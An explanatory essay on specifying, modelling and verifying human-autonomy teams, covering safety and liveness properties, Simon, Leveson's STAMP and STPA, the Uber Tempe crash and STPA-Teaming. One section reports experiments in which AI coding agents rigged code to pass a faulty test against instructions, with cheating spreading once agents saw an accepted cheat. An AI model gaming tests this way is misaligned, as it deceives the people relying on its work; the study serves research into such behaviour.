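# Systems theory for human-autonomy teams: specifying, modelling and verifying that they behave correctly

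## What a human-autonomy team is and what it means for it to be correct

A human-autonomy team consists of one or more people and one or more machines that can act on their own, working interdependently towards a shared goal. A pilot and an automated co-pilot can form such a team, as can a remote assistant and the driverless cars that call for help. The human member is the operator, whatever their job title. These teams work in aviation, defence, medicine and industry, where a mistake by either member, or a misunderstanding between them, can kill people, so someone has to show in advance that the team will behave acceptably.

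*Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction*, a review of ways to prove things about robots that work around people, calls it unrealistic to verify a complete human-robot system, because physical systems are uncertain, people differ, and the two affect each other. Engineers instead work on simplified models and on one part at a time. Much of the theory concerns when something proved about these simplified parts still holds for the complete, real team.

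### Teams, tools and three ways of sharing the work

*Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, 2025), a NASA paper on electric aircraft that take off vertically, defines a team by its members' interdependence and adds that a machine teammate needs some operational independence. Members can be interdependent in their activity (one member's task depends on another's) or in the outcome (the team's success or failure has consequences for each member). A torque wrench is not independent enough to be a teammate, since it does nothing until somebody turns it. Ordinary automation is harder to classify. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes automation, which depends on outside control, from an autonomous system, which determines its own actions.

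In practice, it is unclear what counts as a human-autonomy team. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) sorts 53 experimental papers by team structure and finds that the term "human-AI team" covers five main types. One experiment paired a person with face-recognition software to decide who might enter a building; another put two people and an AI on an aerial photography mission. A finding about the first may have little bearing on the second. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) describes an older test from automation research, under which a machine can take part in joint work only if people can see what it is doing, predict what it will do next and direct it. Researchers still disagree, the paper adds, over whether passing this test makes a machine a teammate.

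For safety, the label "team" probably matters less than whether the outcome depends on choices by both the human and the autonomous system. When it does, some familiar kinds of safety evidence are no longer enough. Neogi and colleagues observe that aircraft certification rules implicitly treat the aircraft as the tool of a pilot who is responsible for its safe operation.

One common way to share the work is for the machine to propose and the operator to approve. In 18 of the 54 experiments that Hughes and Habli analysed, the person's job was to accept or reject an AI recommendation. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) works through an invented air traffic control system of this kind. When an aircraft requests an unplanned landing, the controller and the software each work out where to fit it into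 the sequence, and the controller then accepts the software's recommendation or uses their own plan. This protects against bad recommendations only to the extent that the controller has a chance to judge them. If the recommendations take too long to understand, the controller may start ignoring them, or may accept them without understanding them.

An operator can also supervise a machine that acts without needing approval. Inside Unmanned Systems' *EASA discusses autonomous operations in new artificial intelligence paper* describes a system, apparently for taxiing aircraft automatically, that senses nearby objects and people while the flight crew monitor it and can override or disconnect it at any time. The machine has the authority to act, but the crew remain responsible for the result, so they have to keep monitoring it, which takes effort. Neogi and colleagues describe a simulated day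 of drone deliveries, with five vehicles and 60 flights, into which researchers at Penn State introduced a degraded battery. None of the monitoring schemes they tried detected it perfectly, and accuracy varied with who had which information and when the check took place.

In the third arrangement, the operator and machine are peers. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives the example of a descent in its 2024 guidance on machine learning. The machine manages speed through the throttle and airbrakes, while the pilot manages the aircraft's attitude and trim. Each task belongs to only one of them at a time, but they can reallocate tasks during the flight. Each member's task still disturbs the other's, because lowering the nose makes the aircraft speed up.

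EASA reserves the word "teaming" for Level 2 systems, which can select and carry out actions under the operator's oversight. At Level 3, which EASA (2026) took up in the proposed third issue of its guidance, the operator may be remote or absent. By EASA's standard, the controller who approves recommendations has only an assistant (Level 1). Any account of team safety should still include such operators, because a bad recommendation and a hurried approval can together cause harm that neither would cause alone.

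### What "correct" means

Suppose a robot carries supplies to a storeroom. It must never enter the room while a person is inside, and it must eventually deliver its load. An operator watches the room through a camera and presses a button to let the robot in.

A trace is the record of every relevant variable over one run of the system. Three will do here: whether the robot is in the room, whether a person is, and whether the load has arrived. The team can produce a great many traces, depending on who walks where and when the operator presses the button. A specification is a requirement written precisely enough to sort those traces into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The team $T$ is correct with respect to a specification $\varphi$ when every trace it can produce is acceptable:

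$$\mathrm{Traces}(T) \subseteq \mathrm{Acceptable}(\varphi)$$

A single trace outside the acceptable set is a counterexample and makes the team incorrect. Correctness is thus a relation between a system and a specification, so the claim that the robot is "correct" is incomplete without a statement of what the robot was supposed to do.

This setup is standard, and researchers usually write the specification in temporal logic, a language for describing traces with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (2025), a survey, counted 90 papers that used temporal logic to specify the properties they checked. Another 21 used a probabilistic version, which can limit the probability of a bad trace instead of forbidding it outright, often a more realistic requirement when people are involved.

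Four runs of the storeroom show how the two requirements come apart.

| Run | What happens | Never enters while someone is inside | Eventually delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person leaves, robot enters and delivers | Met | Met |
| 2 | Person stays for ever, robot waits for ever | Met | Broken |
| 3 | Robot enters while the person is inside, and delivers | Broken | Met |
| 4 | Robot enters an empty room, person walks in, robot delivers | Met | Met |

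"Never enters while someone is inside" is a safety property, which means that something bad must never happen. A run that breaks it does so at some first moment, and nothing later can undo the violation. "Eventually delivers" is a liveness property, which means that something good must eventually happen. No finite record can refute it, because a robot that has waited for six hours may still deliver in the seventh. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* gives an example of each from aviation. An aircraft's control system must never be in take-off and landing modes at once (safety), and it must eventually reach a desirable state such as cruising altitude (liveness).

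Specifications need both kinds of property, because a robot that never leaves its charging point satisfies the storeroom's safety property without doing any work. The same review gives the example of a car joining a motorway, where the safest course is to wait until no other vehicle is near, but this is impractical on a busy road. In practice, engineers often replace "eventually" with a deadline, such as "within ten minutes of the request". A deadline is technically a safety property, because there is a definite moment at which the robot misses it, so a program monitoring the robot at work can check it.

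If the person in run 2 never leaves, no robot could meet both requirements. Delivery depends on people eventually leaving and on the operator then pressing the button. If the robot relies on the button alone, safety depends on the operator pressing it only when the room is empty. Any proof about the robot therefore depends on assumptions about people, and engineers can write these assumptions and the robot's guarantee together as a contract.

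Run 4 meets both requirements but leaves a person shut in a storeroom with a moving robot. Verification, which checks that a system or a model of it meets its specification, would pass this run. Validation should catch the problem, because it checks whether the specification and the model fit what people need and what the world is like. The fault here is in the wording, which forbids *entering* an occupied room, when people presumably wanted the robot and a person never to be in the room together. This stronger requirement is harder to meet because the robot cannot stop somebody from opening the door. Meeting it may require a lock, or an operator who keeps watching after pressing the button.

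### Simplifying and splitting

Abstraction means replacing a system with a simpler model that keeps what matters for the property under study. The fuel level in an aircraft's tanks varies continuously, but software deciding whether to divert may depend only on whether the level has fallen below the reserve. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, point out that high-level decision software usually acts on alerts that a value has or has not reached some threshold, rather than on exact sensor values. This reduces a huge, perhaps infinite, range of physical situations to a set of discrete states that a program can search. The storeroom example already uses abstraction, because "a person is inside" stands in for everything the camera records. A safety proof for the model also holds for the real system if the model allows for everything relevant that the real system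 can do. If the model leaves out the possibility that a person is crouching behind a shelf, the proof is still valid for the model but may not hold for the room.

Decomposition means splitting a system and its requirements into parts that people can build and check separately. Aircraft makers start from what the aircraft must do, derive requirements for its systems, and allocate those to hardware and software, each with its own development standard. Fisher and colleagues divide an unmanned aircraft into a decision-maker, an autopilot and the physical machine, because different methods suit each: exhaustive checking for the decisions, mathematical analysis and simulation for the autopilot, and real-world tests for the hardware. They deliberately limit their proof about the decision-maker to showing that it never picks an option that is unsafe according to the information it holds. In the storeroom,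 such a proof would usefully show that the robot never enters a room it has recorded as occupied, but it would not cover a room where the camera missed someone. Whether safety can be divided this way is disputed, because some hazards arise only from how the parts interact.

### What autonomy adds

Engineers used both techniques long before machines made many decisions of their own. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), the report of three workshops, explains why methods that work for other engineered systems have had less effect on autonomous ones. Autonomous systems often operate in surroundings that are partly unknown and can change unpredictably. They tend to contain components that learn. They also share decisions with operators and hand control to them at certain points, and this coordination can fail.

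Learned components make decomposition harder because nobody writes down their behaviour. A neural network that recognises people, for example, learns to do so from training data. Engineers can require the storeroom camera's software to detect a person, but they can't fully specify what a person looks like in pixels. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledges that it may be difficult to describe such behaviour fully by deriving requirements for each part from those for the system, as engineers do for conventional systems. EASA took a cautious approach in its 2024 guidance, under which it would at first accept components trained on labelled examples only below the two most critical assurance levels.

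Open environments are mainly a problem for abstraction, because a model has to allow for everything that may happen, and no one can list all of that outside a controlled setting such as a fenced-off factory floor. Engineers therefore specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work, and make no claims about how it behaves outside them. Topcu and colleagues write that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context.

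Robots of a given type are much alike, but *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* notes that there is no model of a typical human and that people change as they work. They tire over a day, and they cut corners as a machine becomes familiar. A procedure can state what the operator should do, but it cannot ensure that the operator does it, whereas a program determines what a conventional controller does.

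Operators can also prevent accidents by acting outside the written procedure. Neogi and colleagues cite a study of major incidents in which pilots had averted a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions played a part in 55% of them, and in over 45% of those cases no checklist or procedure existed for the malfunction, so the pilots did something that nobody had specified. A model that confines the operator to the written procedure leaves out these rescues as well as the operator's lapses.

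Engineers working on a real team first identify its hazards, the states that can lead to a loss, such as a robot and a person being in the storeroom together. From these they derive requirements precise enough to check. They then model the operator, the machine and the surroundings, and divide each team requirement between the members. For example, the operator must look before pressing the button, and the robot must stop if somebody appears. Next they verify the parts and the combination. Once the team is in service, monitors check for broken requirements and also for broken assumptions, for example when an operator has begun pressing the button without looking. The evidence from all these steps goes into an assurance case, a structured argument that the team is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers seldom complete the steps strictly in order. They might discover Run 4, for instance, only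 when they model the door, and would then have to return to the requirements.

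## When a system can be judged by its parts and when it cannot

An engineer who gives the operator one duty and the robot another, then checks each separately, assumes that they will behave the same way when they work together. Systems theory, the study of how parts of any kind combine into wholes, offers good arguments for and against that assumption.

### Weak links and strong ones

The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon made the classic case for taking systems apart in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He describes two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who each build watches of about 1,000 parts. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora makes stable pieces of about ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger piece, and then joins ten of the larger pieces, so when the phone rings he loses only the piece he is working on. If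 the chance of a call while either man adds a part is one in a hundred, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch. Simon concludes that complex things that arise in stages will mostly consist of stable pieces made of smaller stable pieces.

That explains why systems have parts. To show that the parts can safely be examined one at a time, Simon relied on a property he called near-decomposability, meaning that the links within parts are much stronger than the links between them. Suppose a building has perfectly insulated outer walls, fairly good insulation between rooms, and flimsy partitions that divide each room into cubicles. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After several hours, the temperatures within each room have evened out, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at almost the same temperature.

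Let $x$ be the list of all the cubicle temperatures. In modern notation, the heat flow follows

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (B + \varepsilon C)\,x$$

where $B$ holds the strong links inside rooms, $C$ holds the links between rooms, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. An engineer who drops $\varepsilon C$ can solve each room by itself. The resulting error grows at first roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon t$, so the separate answers are good for a while and then stop being good. Simon puts the result as two propositions. In the short run, each part behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends on them only in aggregate, so a single thermometer in each room is enough to predict the rest.

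Simon admits that this is a strong property, which vanishingly few conceivable systems have, though he thinks it is common in nature. A team can lose it more easily than a building can. The links in the heat equation have fixed strengths, so a weak link stays weak. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a commentary on his work, names non-linearity as a problem for the idea. The button that returns control of a self-driving car to its operator carries almost no information and may go unused for hours. Its average traffic would make the link seem negligible, but one press transfers the whole task of driving.

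Parts of a system can have strong, specific interactions even when they are far apart. Simon gives nerve cells and telephone wires as examples of how this happens, and a remote assistant's data link is another. To rely on near-decomposability, an engineer therefore has to show that the links between team members stay weak in every state that matters, including emergencies, and that the period of interest is too short for small influences to accumulate.

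### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the best-known critic of this approach to safety. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) describes an accident at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water into a condenser. Its programmers were told to make it leave every control as it was and sound an alarm if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant. Catalyst had already gone into the reactor, and the computer had only just started to increase the cooling water, when a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox. The computer sounded the alarm and held the water at its low rate. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the atmosphere.

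Every component, including the software, did what its specification required, so more reliable components would not have helped. Leveson concludes that safety is an emergent property, meaning that it depends on how the parts interact. An engineer can state a valve's reliability, its likelihood of meeting its specification, without knowing much about the rest of the plant, but it makes no sense to ask whether the valve is *safe* without considering the plant. Spare components can even introduce problems. On one experimental NASA aircraft with two versions of its control system, every software problem in flight testing came from the code that managed the redundancy, while the much simpler control code worked perfectly.

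Leveson therefore treats safety as a control problem. Her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), uses a control loop as its basic unit instead of a chain of failures. A controller, human or automatic, issues control actions that change a process, and sensors or displays provide feedback on the state of that process. The controller chooses its next action using a process model, which represents the current state, how the variables should relate to each other, and how the state can change. A thermostat's model may have one or two variables, whereas air traffic control needs a very large model.

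An accident happens when the loop fails to keep the process within its safety constraints. The controller may issue the wrong action or none, something may stop the action from taking effect, or the feedback may be missing or misleading. A broken component is only one possible cause. The same analysis applies at higher levels, because managers control operators through procedures and audits, and regulators control managers. The *STPA Handbook* bases a hazard analysis method on this model.

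An operator who supervises automation needs two process models, one of the process and one of the automation. In the storeroom, the operator must know whether the room is empty and what the robot will do if somebody walks in after the button press. Either model can be wrong while all the equipment works. Leveson cites major accidents, including Three Mile Island, in which operators commanded a valve to move and took a signal to mean that it had moved, when the signal showed only that power had reached the valve.

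Almost any accident can count as inadequate control under STAMP, so it is hard to imagine one that would refute the model. Leveson presents it as a hypothesis that systems theory is a *useful* way to analyse accidents. The right test seems to be whether people who use STAMP find problems that they would otherwise have missed.

### What a supervisor with few responses can control

STAMP takes its requirements for control from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, whose standard work is *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Any controller needs a goal, a way to affect the system, a model of the system and a way to find out its state. Ashby's law of requisite variety limits what a controller can achieve even when it has all four.

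Variety here means the number of distinct states that something can take, measured on a logarithmic scale. Suppose two disturbances need different responses and the controller gives both the same one. At least one disturbance will then get through. *The Law of Requisite Variety* states the general rule as

$$V(E) \geq V(D) - V(R) - K$$

where $V(D)$ is the variety of the disturbances, $V(R)$ that of the controller's responses, and $V(E)$ that of the outcomes the controller is trying to hold steady. $K$ is the variety that passive buffering absorbs, as insulation absorbs changes in the weather.

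A supervisor of delivery robots might face 12 kinds of trouble with only three commands: stop, continue and go home. Without buffering, at least $\log_2 12 - \log_2 3 = 2$ bits of variety remain, or at least four different outcomes. If only one outcome is acceptable, the supervisor cannot achieve it every time, however skilled or attentive they are.

The calculation assumes that each kind of trouble needs its own response, but designers can sometimes remove that need. If a robot is safe wherever it stops, one stop button deals with all 12 troubles. This may be true on a factory floor, but not for an aircraft in flight or a car in the fast lane of a motorway. Designers can also reduce the disturbances by narrowing the operational design domain, or have the machine handle most of them so that few reach the supervisor. Giving the supervisor more commands helps only if the supervisor can tell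 which one to use and has time to use it. A driver who looks up one second before a collision can still steer and brake, but may not have time to avoid it.

### Lawless's theory of interdependence

William Lawless, a mathematician and psychologist at Paine College in the US state of Georgia, makes a more radical claim than Leveson. He argues that members of a good team give up some of their independence, and that data about them as individuals therefore cannot reveal how the team works. His papers borrow from thermodynamics and, by analogy, from quantum mechanics. A team has to spend some of its resources on holding itself together, and what is left goes into its task. Lawless expresses the trade-off in the form of an uncertainty principle:

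$$\Delta S_{\text{structure}} \cdot \Delta S_{\text{performance}} \geq C$$

The two quantities are the uncertainties in the entropy (roughly, disorder) that the team produces through its structure and through its work, and $C$ is a constant. Both are properties of the whole team, so testing members separately would not reveal the trade-off between them.

The miss rate of a team cannot be calculated from its members' miss rates alone. This part of the argument is uncontroversial and does not depend on thermodynamics. Suppose a camera and an operator each miss one person in ten. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same person one time in a hundred. If both miss everyone in dark clothing and nobody else, both will miss the same person one time in ten. Measuring the camera's and the operator's miss rates separately would give the same results in both cases.

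The more distinctive parts of the theory are harder to use. The theory predicts that redundant members weaken a team by reducing how much the others depend on each other. In a 2019 paper in the journal *Entropy*, Lawless reported support for this from comparisons of large oil companies and of armed forces, where the best performers had fewer surplus workers. But oil companies differ from each other in many other ways, and they are very different from an operator and a car. There is also no agreed way to measure a team's structural entropy, or to fix $C$, before seeing how well the team performs, so an engineer can't use the inequality to decide whether to add a second operator. For now the theory offers a loosely testable prediction and a reasonable warning about testing people and machines separately, but no method a designer could apply.

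Lawless has also applied it to the Uber crash in Tempe, where he faults the car for not giving its operator the information it had sensed. That criticism is fair, and the official timeline supports it without reference to entropy.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board's crash report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last few seconds from the car's data and cameras.

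| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian, classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Reclassifies her repeatedly as "other", vehicle or bicycle; predicts that she will stay still or travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
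| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; can no longer steer around her; suppresses braking | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to slow the car gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

Some of the software's faults had nothing to do with the operator. Each time the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's tracking history, so it treated a woman walking across the road as a series of new objects with no known direction of travel. The designers had also not planned for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing, although Uber trained its operators to expect them. Tests of the software alone could have exposed both faults if they had included such a pedestrian.

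The braking logic, on the other hand, makes sense only in combination with the operator. Uber was worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so when avoiding a collision would take unusually hard or abrupt braking, the software waited one second, during which it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. It gave no alert when the second began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash after that second, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, but it did not brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact. This design assumed that the operator was already watching the road and had seen the danger.

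The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone, and had been looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of entering the straight stretch of road, which was about two seconds before the impact. The car's alert came 1.8 seconds after that point, too late for an operator who relied on it to respond usefully.

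In STAMP's terms, both controllers had a wrong process model and neither had feedback that would correct it in time. The software's model contained an object that would stay out of the car's way. The operator presumably believed that the car was coping. But the two were also linked in a slower way. Research that the NTSB cites on automation complacency, the decline in people's monitoring of automation that seldom fails, finds that they detect failures *less* well when failures are rare. The chance that a given hazard gets past both members is

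$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{software misses}) \times P(\text{operator misses} \mid \text{software misses})$$

and the last term is not a constant that engineers can measure once and reuse. To take invented numbers, suppose the software misses one hazard in 10,000 and a fresh, alert operator misses one in ten of those. Together they miss one in 100,000. If months of uneventful driving raise the operator's share to one in two, the team is five times worse than the calculation said, with no change to the software. An improvement to the software could even cancel part of its own benefit by making the operator less watchful.

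Two earlier decisions had made this operator's attention matter more. Uber switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving, because the two sets of radars might interfere and the brake unit could not choose between competing commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber had also gone from two operators per car to one about five months before the crash, after a new tablet made it easier to record events. Both decisions had a sensible local reason, but the NTSB found that each removed a layer of protection. This finding is a problem for Lawless's view of redundancy, although he could reply that the second operator had a separate job and so was never redundant.

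Tempe supports Leveson less clearly than the reactor does, because one part of the team plainly did not do its job. The car reported no sensor or system failure, and the software behaved as Uber had designed it. But the NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation, and she had broken the company's rule against using phones. Leveson warns that investigators can easily find a broken rule after any accident, because working practice so often departs from written procedure, and that an inquiry which stops there learns little. The NTSB went further and also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators and its lack of measures against complacency. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely looked at the recordings. Testing the operator and the automation separately could have found faults in both, but it would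 not have shown that each was the main protection against the other's faults.

### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

Sumer Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, was able to rerun teams of AI agents with one link removed, which nobody can do with the Tempe crash. The results test whether the behaviour of separate members predicts that of a team. Every member was an AI, so the results are not evidence about how human operators behave.

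*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that every correct program failed, and instructions that forbade rigging their code to pass. They could instead submit a correct program anyway or report the faulty test. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Among those that saw a cheat marked "accepted", 94% went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

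The jump from 7% to 94% probably overstates the effect of the teammate's example. The team instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and when Vaid gave that sentence to single agents, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing another agent cheat. A fairer comparison changes only the number of accepted cheats in the record. Going from none to one raised cheating from 44% to 96% in the model that Vaid used most, and from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1. A test of a lone agent with an empty record would miss this effect. Checking each piece of work did not stop the spread. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

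Tests of single agents did reveal the danger, once they included what a teammate might send. In several of the experiments, Vaid planted a cheat in the record and measured how individual agents responded to it. The same tests showed that Claude Opus 5.5 resisted, reporting the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence than they seem for the view that parts cannot predict the whole.

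Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more on their next problem if they continued in the same conversation, even when the new record was empty (70%, against 32% of agents whose first record had been empty). The difference almost vanished when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes (39% against 32%). Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with a single faulty test, so the size of the effect in other settings is unknown.

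### Where the two camps agree

Simon's and Leveson's views are closer than they first appear. Simon accepts that inferring the behaviour of a whole from its parts and the laws of their interaction can be far from trivial, and he offers near-decomposability as an approximation. Leveson fixes the reactor by requiring a single component, the software, to always open the water valve before the catalyst valve. *Safety III* (2026), a recent statement of the systems approach, describes that approach as an extension of standard system engineering.

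Leveson insists on identifying the constraints on the plant before deriving rules for the software. Nobody could have found the valve rule by studying the software alone, because it comes from the plant constraint that water must be flowing into the condenser whenever catalyst starts to enter the reactor. The rule works only if "open" means open far enough, since some water was flowing during the accident, but too little.

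Both camps can accept a judgement based on parts if the engineers have derived each part's requirements from the hazards of the whole team and found the ways one member can affect another, including slow ones such as an operator's growing trust in a car that rarely fails. Each member must also meet its requirements under everything the others might do to it, including bad examples, late warnings and silence. Engineers can write these conditions down as the assumptions of a contract, and must check them again whenever the team changes. When Uber took the second operator out of its cars, engineers needed to redo any safety argument that relied on two people.

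The remaining disagreement is about whether anyone can find all the routes. The blog post *safe by design* (2020) quotes Leveson as writing that people can usually predict the emergent behaviour of an engineered system, because they designed it and know the design. A commenter replies that many human-factors specialists use "emergent" for behaviour that is unknown by definition. Leveson is probably right about valves and pumps, but engineers know only part of the design of a human-autonomy team, because nobody designed the operator or wrote down how the learned components behave.

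## Finding the hazards that arise between the human and the machine

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a step-by-step search for those routes, based on STAMP. Engineers can begin it while a design is still a sketch and easy to change. The *STPA Handbook*, by Leveson and Thomas (2018), describes an accident of the kind STPA should reveal in advance. In 2012 a Tupolev airliner landed in Moscow so softly, and in such a crosswind, that the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. Without that signal, the software would not deploy the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft on the runway but are dangerous in the air. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and quickly applied high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated forwards and hit a highway embankment. Both the software's rule and the pilots' action would have been right on a normal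 landing.

### The four steps, with a drone and its pilot

Imagine a delivery drone whose autopilot flies a programmed route. A remote pilot watches the drone's video and battery level, and can order it to land on the spot.

The analysts first list the losses, meaning anything that the people with a stake in the system would find unacceptable. Here these are an injury, damage to the drone and an undelivered parcel. The analysts then name the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in some worst-case conditions. Two are enough for this example:

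- H1: the drone is too close to people, vehicles or buildings.
- H2: the drone is in the air without enough charge for a controlled landing.

"The pilot is distracted" does not belong on this list because it is a possible cause of a hazard, and naming causes this early makes it easy to overlook others. "Strong wind" does not belong either, because the designers cannot control it. Leveson and Thomas suggest having no more than about seven to ten hazards at this stage. Inverting each hazard gives a safety constraint, such as "the drone must keep a minimum distance from people, vehicles and buildings", which engineers can later write in logic.

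In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, with the pilot at the top, the autopilot below, and the motors and airframe at the bottom. Downward arrows are commands and upward arrows are feedback. At this stage, a single arrow represents a command even if it passes through a console, a network switch, a satellite and a radio receiver. The arrow means only that the pilot has a way to send the command, not that the drone will receive or obey it.

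The analysts use each controller's responsibilities to work out what feedback that controller needs. For example, a pilot who must land the drone when its charge is running out needs a battery reading to know how much charge remains and a camera to see what is underneath the drone. If the diagram shows no camera, the analysts have already found a flaw in the design.

The third step is to look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas list four ways this can happen.

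| How the action is unsafe | Example for the order to land | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The pilot does not order a landing when the charge will not last to the next landing site | H2 |
| Provided | The pilot orders a landing while the drone is above a busy road | H1 |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The pilot orders a landing after the charge has fallen too low for a controlled descent | H2 |
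| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The pilot, who lands this model by holding down a lever, lets go before it touches the ground | H2 |

The context must describe the true state of the world, such as "while the drone is above a busy road". A pilot's mistaken belief that the drone is above a field is a cause, so it belongs in the next step. Analysts also disregard safeguards here. They would record the second row even if the drone carried a parachute, since the parachute might open too late.

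In the last step, the analysts write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could come about. For example, a competent pilot might order a landing above a road because the video arrives three seconds late. If the drone is flying at 15 metres per second, it is already 45 metres beyond the empty field the pilot sees. The pilot's process model is out of date, even though the video link meets its specification, which allows a three-second delay, and the autopilot lands as soon as it receives the order.

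A controller can also act unsafely because it has failed, because its decision rule is flawed, or because another controller has given it a bad order. Analysts must also ask how a correct command could have the wrong effect. The radio link might lose the order to land, or a gust might push the drone towards the road as it descends.

Requiring the autopilot to check its map and refuse to land on a road is better than telling the pilot to take more care, which would not fix the late video. But a drone that refuses to land may run out of charge in the air, which is H2. The analysts therefore have to repeat the third step for the autopilot's new ability to refuse.

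### Why one controller at a time is not enough

The drone now has two controllers that can affect when and where it lands. Suppose the designers also have the autopilot land the drone when the battery charge falls to 15%, unless the pilot has taken manual control. The pilot gets used to leaving low-battery landings to the autopilot. One day the pilot takes manual control to look at something, forgets that this turns off the automatic landing, and waits for the autopilot to land the drone.

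Ordinary STPA can find this scenario, because the causes it considers include false beliefs about other controllers. Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, give an example from an earlier STPA of a drone fleet. The fleet's software updates the plan so often that the operator is always reviewing a new one, and the operator approves a plan too late, when it no longer meets the mission's objectives. But looking at one controller's actions at a time doesn't prompt an analyst to ask what happens when both controllers fail to act.

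Andrew Kopeikin, an engineer at MIT, developed an extension called STPA-Teaming to supply that prompt. It begins with seven dimensions that describe how controllers are related:

- whether they are people, machines or both
- whether one supervises another or they are peers
- whether they cooperate, compete or have mixed motives
- whether each can reach all the others, only some, or none
- whether they exchange messages, observe each other or have to predict what the others will do
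- whether their roles are fixed, changing or improvised
- whether their designers developed them together or they first meet in the field

A team's position on these dimensions can change during a flight. The pilot and autopilot exchange messages while the radio link works, but if the link drops, the pilot has to predict what the autopilot will do.

Kopeikin then identifies nine dynamics, or ways in which controllers work together. The drone can illustrate all of them.

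| Dynamic | Example |
|---|---|
| Lateral coordination | Two pilots agree who will watch which drone, and neither commands the other |
| Mutually closing control loops | The pilot spots obstacles and the autopilot steers, so each supplies part of the loop |
| Cognitive alignment | The pilot and autopilot have the same information about who is flying |
| Shared authority | Either can start a landing |
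| Transfer of authority | The pilot takes manual control and later gives it back |
| Dynamic authority | The autopilot gains permission to land by itself when the charge is low |
| Dynamic hierarchy | In an emergency, the autopilot gives instructions and the pilot follows them |
| Dynamic membership | A second drone joins the mission |
| Dynamic connectivity | The radio link drops and returns |

The main change to STPA is in its third step, where analysts look for unsafe combinations of actions. These can come from a gap in authority (nobody lands the drone), an overlap (the pilot and autopilot steer towards different landing sites) or a transfer (the pilot lets go before the autopilot has taken over). They can also come from a mismatch, such as when the pilot is responsible for a landing that only the autopilot can now carry out.

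The number of combinations grows quickly. If two controllers can each provide or withhold two actions, there are $2^4 = 16$ cases. In general, $n$ controllers with $m$ on/off actions each give

$$2^{nm}$$

cases. Two controllers with five actions each therefore give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, and a third controller raises this to 32,768. Timing adds more cases. For two controllers and two actions, Kopeikin and colleagues list eight orderings, such as one controller starting its action before the other has ended its own. Each case also needs checking in different contexts.

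In his 2024 doctoral thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, Kopeikin handles this growth with an abstraction-based algorithm that also automates part of the work. According to Neogi and colleagues, the method enumerates the combinations, refines and prunes them, and ranks them by priority.

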